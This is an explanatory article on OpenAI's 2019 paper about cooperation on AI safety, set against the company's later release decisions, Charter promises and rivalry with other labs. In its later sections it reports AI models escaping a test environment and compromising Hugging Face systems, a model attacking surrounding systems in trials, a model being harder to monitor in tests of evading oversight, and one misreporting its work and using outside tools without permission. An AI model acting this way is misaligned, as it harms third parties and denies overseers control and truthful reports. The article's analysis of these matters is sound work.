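# OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation and safety, compared with its later competitive conduct

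## What did the 2019 paper and blog post argue?

In July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, the OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that rivalry could lead AI companies to spend too little on making their systems safe, and looked for conditions under which companies could cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else. OpenAI published a shorter companion post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, on 10 July. OpenAI has since become one of the strongest competitors in the field, so the paper gives outsiders a standard, from inside the company, for judging its later conduct.

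In mid-2019, OpenAI had no commercial products. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its original nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company employed around 100 people, who worked on capabilities, safety and policy. Its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They also wrote that a competitive race would make it hard to prioritise safety.

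Amanda Askell, the paper's lead author, was a research scientist in ethics and policy at OpenAI with a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile *Amanda Askell*. Miles Brundage had come to the company from academic policy research. Y Combinator's podcast episode *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) lists him as a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a doctoral candidate at Arizona State University. Gillian Hadfield, who holds degrees in law and economics, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, signed the companion post with Askell and Brundage, but Hadfield did not. Askell, Brundage and Clark had appeared together earlier in 2019 in the 80,000 Hours interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, where Brundage already described collective action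 problems as a worry shared by people who study near-term and long-term harms from AI.

### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Competition does not normally make companies sell dangerous goods. Askell built a Harvard talk around this point in April 2019, according to the outline in the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019). In most industries, customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators penalise or forbid the worst practices. A drug company that rushed an untested drug to market would face all three pressures. In the paper, Askell and her co-authors argue that each is weaker for AI.

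Customers cannot inspect the safety of a complex machine-learning model, any more than they can inspect the software that flies an aeroplane. Waiting for accidents to reveal which systems are unsafe is a poor way to learn if some accidents are irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their models are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. A company can therefore overrate the safety of its own product in good faith and invest too little in making it safe.

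Liability has a different weakness: much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. For example, a biased tool that a court uses to assess defendants before trial harms the defendants rather than the tool's buyer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so widespread that a court would struggle to hold one company responsible. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so a company has little financial reason to consider damage beyond that amount.

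Very little regulation dealt with AI in 2019. The three authors expected good rules to be difficult to write, because regulators would need detailed technical knowledge and companies could move to a more lenient country. They thought bad rules could even add to the risk. But they were not hostile to regulation in general, and OpenAI's companion post cited airlines as an industry that benefits commercially from strict government attention to safety.

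Later research mostly supports this part of the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may lack sufficient incentive to reduce harms to third parties, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model and several others that build competing products on it. In this model, competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. The 2019 argument therefore fits the developers of large models better than the firms that build on them.

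### How being first leads to a race

Weak incentives matter more when companies have a reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues argue that first-mover advantage gives them one. The first company to release a new kind of system can win customers who will find it hard to switch later, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Safety work takes time and money, and if a company could use those resources to release sooner, each month of extra testing puts some of that advantage at risk.

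If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' expected places get worse, so the rivals have a reason to cut too. If they all do, they end up in roughly the order in which they started, but with riskier systems. In this race to the bottom on safety, each company cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do the same. The 2019 paper took this mechanism from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and found that extra teams, and extra enmity between them, can increase the danger.

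The companion post describes two invented cases. In one, a company releases an image recognition model before its engineers have properly tested it in real conditions, because it fears that a competitor will take the market. In the other, a company puts semi-autonomous software on drones, knowing that the feature that explains the software's decisions gives misleading reassurance. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, and other companies ship similar features until there is a catastrophe.

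Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone involved would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Such problems can be good for the public. A price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from escaping it. A race to the bottom on safety differs because it leaves the public worse off too. The argument depends on companies wanting to build safer systems than the race allows. Askell and her co-authors believed that many did, but they gave no measurements to show it.

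Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn later formalized the argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm shifts resources towards speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. A footnote in the 2019 paper allows for a similar case, in which the winner considers its own system worse than nothing but releases it because a rival's would be even worse.

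### When cooperation pays

The centre of the paper is a small piece of game theory. Two companies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. To cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which means building AI whose risks most people would find tolerable, on evidence they would accept, and being willing to delay or abandon a system. To defect is to let that investment drop. One company's payoffs look like this:

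| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the company assigns to its rival cooperating. Cooperation is then rational for the company if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the expected value of cooperating and the right side is the expected value of defecting. The rival makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and estimate of the company. Each letter stands for one of the five factors that favour cooperation, and the companion post gives an everyday example of each.

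| Letter | What it measures | Factor | Helpful change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the rival cooperates | High trust | Higher | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| a | Value when both cooperate | Shared upside | Higher | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms meet to exchange methods |
| b | Value of cooperating alone | Low exposure | Higher, meaning a smaller loss | Firms that comply with the EU's lead-solder rules lose little to a violator, since selling there requires compliance |
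| c | Value of defecting alone | Low advantage | Lower | A non-standard USB connector fits few devices, so its maker gains little |
| d | Value when both defect | Shared downside | Lower | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up a body to evaluate one another's plants |

(One footnote in the paper appears to swap b and c when it lists these changes. The table follows the inequality, which agrees with the main text.)

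This example uses the reference's own numbers, a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. Cooperating is worth 4p, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the value of p, so no level of trust makes cooperation rational. If a penalty lowers c to 3, defecting is worth 2p + 1, and cooperating is better once p exceeds 1/2. If the value of mutual defection, d, also falls to 0.5, perhaps because an accident would discredit the whole industry, the threshold drops to 1/3.

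The order of the changes matters. With c still at 5, lowering d to 0.5 doesn't make cooperation the better choice, because defecting (4.5p + 0.5) still beats cooperating (4p) at every p. Trust doesn't help either until the reward for defecting alone falls or the reward for mutual cooperation rises. Game theorists call the starting position a Prisoner's Dilemma and the position after the penalty a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Askell and her co-authors observe that the Stag Hunt is easier to solve.

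"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" also warns that modeling the problem as a single round makes it look harder than it is, because real companies meet repeatedly. The threat of retaliation lowers the value of defecting today, and the promise of future cooperation raises the value of cooperating, so repetition can turn the first game into the second. Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves, since a company that sees its rival trusting it less has reason to trust the rival less in return.

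Fudenberg and Koh (2026) list the 2019 paper among analyses without a formal model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they model two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If a summary measure of the disaster risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), evenly matched firms cannot sustain lasting restraint in the simplest kind of equilibrium, where each reacts only to the current state of the race. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, either pattern can hold, depending on what each firm expects of the other, much as in the worked example after the penalty. The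 result gives "shared downside" more weight than the 2019 paper did, because fear of disaster can restrain both firms without any outside penalty if the risk is high enough.

### Four strategies for changing the odds

Askell had said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI policy was moving from describing problems to looking for mechanisms that might solve them. The paper's four strategies are part of that effort, and each is meant to change some of the variables in the inequality.

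The list begins with promoting accurate beliefs. Companies may ignore real risks, care too much about their position relative to rivals, or think their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting those mistakes can change how companies see all four payoffs, and public knowledge that rivals share a concern increases trust. The authors also advised against needlessly adversarial talk about AI development, because such talk could become self-fulfilling.

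They next proposed joint research, for instance on formal verification of AI systems, shared datasets for safety work, or defences against synthetic media, and added that any such project would have to comply with antitrust law. They linked joint research to all five factors. Companies that share a solution to a safety problem give up less by being cautious, which reduces both exposure and the advantage of defecting. Through regular contact, each company also learns what the others are working on. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, successful safety research would raise g and so lower both cutoffs.

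Opening AI development to oversight and feedback is meant to affect trust, exposure and advantage, and also shared downside if companies open up gradually. The suggested methods include explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit the laboratory and paying people to find faults. Later theory qualifies this strategy more than the others. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide progress on internal models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. But Armstrong and colleagues had found that more information about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the effect depends on what companies learn. They compete less if they learn they are far apart, and may cut corners if they learn they are close. Openness about safety practices therefore looks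 safer than openness about capabilities.

The last strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones, which the authors thought could help with all five factors if done well. They mention public praise and criticism, economic rewards, legal penalties and early access to new computing hardware. Their own evidence suggests that industry may need government help to do this. They contrast the nuclear industry's inspection body, generally regarded as a success, with a weaker self-regulation programme in the chemical industry, and suggest that the difference may be that a government regulator could monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

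The factors do little to help rank these strategies, since nearly every strategy is supposed to improve nearly every factor. The worked example gives some guidance, because it shows that when c exceeds a, better information about a rival's good intentions will not be enough and the payoffs themselves have to change.

### The limits the authors set

Askell and colleagues described their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and declined to make predictions. They assumed at least a moderate first-mover advantage but conceded that it might not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find both possibilities in one model, where first-mover advantages can produce premature releases but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment. Askell and colleagues also mostly treated companies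 as if they cared only about profit, though they said that they did not find this plausible and that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" acknowledged that a yes-or-no choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and they can underinvest without meaning to. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. These difficulties complicate any attempt to classify a real company's conduct as defection.

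"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that cooperation on safety would probably be harder when the leading companies are close together. Saving a little time can then decide who leads, so each company has more to gain by cutting its safety investment and less confidence that the others won't cut theirs. The paper does not ask companies to stop competing. It counts a company as cooperative if it maintains its safety investment, however hard it competes on research, products or price.

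The paper was research and did not bind OpenAI or anyone else. It cites two of OpenAI's own practices as examples. One is the staged release of its language model GPT-2, then under way, from smaller to larger versions. The other is the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

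## Did OpenAI rush its releases in the way the paper warned against?

The post OpenAI published alongside its 2019 paper describes an invented image-recognition company that skips proper testing for fear of a competitor. To show that OpenAI has done the same, a critic needs evidence that its testing was inadequate and that fear of a rival was the reason. A short testing period doesn't prove either, because automated tests are quicker than manual ones and a small update needs less testing than a new kind of system. Most of the accusations come from anonymous employees speaking to reporters, and most of the replies come from OpenAI itself, so outsiders can rarely check either.

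### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

GPT-2's staged release, which the 2019 paper cited as an example, is a natural baseline for judging OpenAI's later releases. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version at first, citing the danger of misuse, and withheld the full model until 5 November. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). In August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, and OpenAI still waited until November. But it had little to lose by waiting, since GPT-2 was not a product and brought in no revenue.

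In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of this caution in a post called "How we think about safety and alignment". It wrote that it had been more cautious with GPT-2 than the model's power warranted because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It now saw progress as continuous and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public and correcting problems as they appear. Brundage, who had left the company the year before, accused it of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

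The 2019 paper supports Brundage on this point. Askell and colleagues treated sudden jumps in AI progress as a hypothesis that some people held, and wrote that a first-mover advantage could exist without such jumps. Brundage co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent evidence, but it predates the dispute by almost six years.

The larger disagreement is about the burden of proof. Brundage thought the new post implied that OpenAI should keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 paper's definition of responsible development puts the burden on the developer. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit that description. Iterative deployment also makes later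 episodes harder to judge, because a company that does some of its testing after release can shorten the tests before release without believing that it has lowered its standards.

### ChatGPT and its effect on rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was developing a chatbot, and had told employees to launch one within weeks. The leaders gave staff a different reason, saying the launch would show OpenAI how people used such a system before it released a stronger one. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a note on the article, the programmer Willison thought it strongly supported the theory that the board had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that month because of disagreements about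 speed to market and safety research.

The case that OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little is weaker. OpenAI's business customers already had access to the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and the main new feature was the chat interface. OpenAI had also finished training the more capable GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until 14 March 2023, saying it had spent six months making it safer.

ChatGPT had a clearer effect on other companies. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, according to The New York Times, and on 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. That October, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed the episode in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper is about how companies and governments can make their promises about AI believable by taking actions that would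 hurt them if the promises were false. They argued that ChatGPT had pushed competitors to speed up or bypass their internal safety and ethics reviews, citing Google's new fast track for approving products. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its model Claude until another company had released something similar.

If they were right, OpenAI helped start a race to the bottom on safety, whether or not its own testing was good enough. Anthropic suffered what the 2019 paper calls exposure, the harm of cooperating when others don't, because OpenAI reached the public first.

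Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her about it and then emailed colleagues that it was dangerous for the company, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. As reported, Altman objected to the harm to OpenAI and did not dispute the paper's claims about Google.

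### GPT-4o and the shorter tests of 2025

The strongest case of a rushed release is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week to test the model and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee said OpenAI had basically failed at its own process. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

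In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported a motive for the launch date, saying that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened the day after the launch, on 14 May. The Journal also reported that staff had nine days for testing and worked very long hours without time to double-check their results. The two newspapers relied largely on unnamed people, but they agree that the fixed launch date left less time for safety work. Launching one day before a rival's event was also a small commercial gain to weigh against the time for testing.

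On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times cited sources who said that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, where testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote that month that it had examined OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. On 15 April, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) also linked the pressure to deploy quickly to a change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for testing models for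 severe risks. The change took account of what rivals released.

Efficiency can explain part of such a large reduction. Automation shortens the tests that a company already knows how to run, but it helps less when testers need time to discover what a model can do, which is the kind of work the GPT-4 tester described. Still, the sources inferred the motive from inside the company, and their account includes nothing as specific as the date of Google's conference.

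Three months later, in July 2025, Altman instead postponed a release for more safety tests. OpenAI had been about to publish an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that this was the model's second delay of the summer. Altman said that OpenAI could not withdraw the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it had published them. On the day he announced the delay, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, a competing open model, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. OpenAI released its model on 5 August. So even during the period of shortened tests, OpenAI could accept a delay while a rival launched, at least when a mistake would have been permanent.

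### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

Two employees had warned top executives months earlier. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes emails in which they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Employees also told Wired that pressure to ship had contributed to the breach.

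OpenAI's own statements support part of the warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it added that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but had not used it in its own tests. One possible reason is the extra computing power required. OpenAI estimates that its new, wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount needed to run the models it covers.

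There were also warning signs shortly before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an internal investigation that found training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts said the models might already have reached the point at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development.

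This episode does not exactly match the 2019 example, because the harm came from the tests themselves. One of the two models involved had only just come out and the other was unreleased. But Askell and colleagues counted security during development as part of responsible development, and the emails concern that security. The link to competition is less certain. Investors, customers and internal targets can shape a release schedule, as can rivals, and the published accounts do not quote an executive naming a competitor. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos attributed the breach partly to the competitive pressure that the 2019 paper described. This makes a competitive motive plausible but does not show what OpenAI's executives were thinking.

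### The Astra pause

Within weeks of the breach, OpenAI slowed its work on a new family of models called Astra. It paused several kinds of work and restarted them at different times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, and paused internal work with it that did not meet new security rules |
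| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

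A Critical rating means a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's staff reached their first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company made it public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra and said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

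Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. On 20 August, Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said things were still very far from normal. OpenAI also slowed down alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had said days before the announcement of 18 August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Toner, who had left the board in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. OpenAI had competitive reasons to continue, so the pause suggests that fear of rivals did not always decide its timing.

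Less flattering explanations may all be partly true. OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development at the Critical level, so it was keeping an old promise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was sincere but that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The breach had also changed the company's incentives, because a second public failure would have done OpenAI much more damage.

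The length of the delay is also hard to determine because OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the timing had been unclear even before the pause. The model came out 27 days after the first announcement, in a week when Anthropic, Google and Meta also announced updates. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) described the new model as clearly OpenAI's answer to Fable 5.

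OpenAI used the time for safety work. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. But OpenAI admitted at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. It called this decline serious and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and they don't show whether another month would have solved the monitoring problem.

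The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was otherwise more capable than earlier ones, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it.

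OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra closely fits the 2019 paper's idea of responsible development, which includes being willing to abandon a system. But OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because it could drop one version without leaving the market to competitors. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called "breakneck".

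### Competition or only speed?

GPT-4o is the only release for which there is direct reporting that OpenAI compressed its safety tests and that a rival's event was the reason. It comes closest to the case the 2019 post warned about, although OpenAI denies that it cut corners. Competition probably determined when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but there is little evidence that its testing was inadequate.

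The 2025 testing reports and the 2026 security warnings show OpenAI putting speed ahead of caution. Competition is a likely cause in both cases, but nobody has documented its role in detail. The 2026 case is more serious because harm followed and OpenAI has since conceded that its monitoring had gaps.

OpenAI held something back in four cases: GPT-2, the open-weight model, the Astra pause and GPT-6.1 Astra. It faced strong rivals in the last three, so it does not always ship as fast as it can. However, it made the two 2026 decisions after the breach, when it had already seen the harm a failure would cause.

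## How has OpenAI treated its rivals and regulation since?

Askell and colleagues wanted AI companies to trust one another and the law to make cutting corners less rewarding. OpenAI can affect both without releasing anything, through the promises it makes to rivals and the rules it supports or opposes. It made its most unusual promise before the paper was published.

### The stop-and-assist clause

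In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

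In the terms of the 2019 paper, this clause is a promise to cooperate when OpenAI would gain most from defecting. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, presented the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

The clause may have been weaker than it looked almost from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership on 22 July 2019, twelve days after the paper's companion post. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, kept notes on the negotiations. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on them for their April 2026 New Yorker article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" According to the summary in Tech Brew, protecting the clause was Amodei's top safety demand, and he discovered as the deal closed that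 Microsoft could veto any merger under it.

This is one participant's account, and he now competes with OpenAI. A veto over mergers would also have left OpenAI free to stop competing and to help a rival in other ways. Even so, it would have given a commercial partner control over the most far-reaching kind of help, and readers of the Charter had no way to know. (The Microsoft contract also had a separate AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the end of that one to 27 April 2026.)

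On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not mention the Charter or repeat the promise to step aside. Altman wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation could include many rivals at once, so in one way it is broader than the old clause. But the post set no condition that would trigger it and did not require OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026) took the post to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

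In formal terms, that reading goes too far, because OpenAI never withdrew the Charter. In October 2025, it made promises about the Charter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not object to its restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) records a slightly stronger commitment, to use those principles. Neither party can end the California agreement without the other's written consent. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change, listed the stop-and-assist commitment among those that survived.

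The Charter is still in force, but it is hard to say what that requires of OpenAI. Almost nobody outside the company can check whether it applies the principles it publishes. A later review, Not For Private Gain (2026), found the clause still on OpenAI's website in September but very little public indication of how the company regards it. Insiders told The New Yorker that the Charter no longer guides OpenAI's behaviour. In "Our principles", Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, yet the same post leaves out the clause without explaining why.

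### Has the trigger been met?

In March 2026 critics argued that OpenAI should stop competing and help one of its rivals, because AGI was probably less than two years away by OpenAI's own leaders' forecasts and rivals' models were at least as good as OpenAI's.

The forecast is the easier part to defend. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman later said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. If they were even roughly right, a close competitor could well have had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

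But the clause applies only if the other project gets close "before we do". Altman was talking about OpenAI's own system, so the best evidence that AGI is near also suggests that OpenAI might get there first. A rival that leads on some tests for a few months has not shown that it will reach AGI sooner. In 2018, OpenAI seems to have imagined a race with a clear front-runner, and the Charter offers no guidance for when several companies are months apart.

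The rival must also be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter defines neither term. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it presents safety as its purpose, but some of its researchers have doubts. Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, Axios reported. His colleague Evan Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but conceded that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could use doubts like these to rule out any competitor, and it would have a commercial reason to do so.

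The March argument therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI has broken its promise, but it is more persuasive as a complaint that the company hasn't prepared to keep it. Eight years after writing the clause, OpenAI has not publicly explained which projects might qualify, who would decide, or what assistance would involve. Not For Private Gain asked the company to address this in its first annual report on its mission. Until it does, rivals have little reason to rely on the commitment, because OpenAI can always say that the conditions for it haven't been met yet.

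### Adjusting safeguards to rivals

The Charter covers the case where a careful rival pulls ahead of OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area of risk if another developer builds or releases a system with high-risk capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached several conditions. It must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said this last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", the danger the 2019 paper described. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had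 not updated the framework since April 2025, although the company had announced in August that a revision was coming.

The main argument for the provision is that safeguards do less good once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Someone refused by OpenAI's model can use a competitor's, and strict rules may mostly drive customers to the least careful company. Publishing the conditions for relaxing a rule is also better than relaxing it quietly. Anthropic had already put a similar provision in its safety policy in October 2024.

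In the paper's terms, the provision lowers OpenAI's exposure. In the earlier example, the payoffs after the penalty were a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1, and cooperation was the better choice once p exceeded 1/2. If the provision raises b to 0.5, cooperating is worth 3.5p + 0.5 and defecting is still worth 2p + 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. OpenAI then needs less trust in its rivals to keep its standards up.

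However, a rival that used to put the chance of OpenAI keeping its standards at 60% might now put it at 40%. If the rival still needs a chance of at least 50% to cooperate, it switches to defecting. But the provision is also a mild threat, because a company gains less by dropping its safeguards if OpenAI can respond, and Askell and colleagues thought the prospect of retaliation could help sustain cooperation. Much of the harm from this form of retaliation falls on the public, though. If every company adopted the rule, each could keep its safeguards just above those of the least careful developer, which would in effect set the standard for all of them.

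OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as comparable and whether overall risk has risen. But Not For Private Gain's long list of complaints about the framework includes no case of OpenAI using the provision.

### Cooperation with competitors

Some of the paper's proposals have been carried out. In July 2023 OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes shared safety practices and supports outside research, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum is much weaker than the nuclear industry's inspection body, which the paper cited as a success, because its members do not inspect one another and no regulator backs it.

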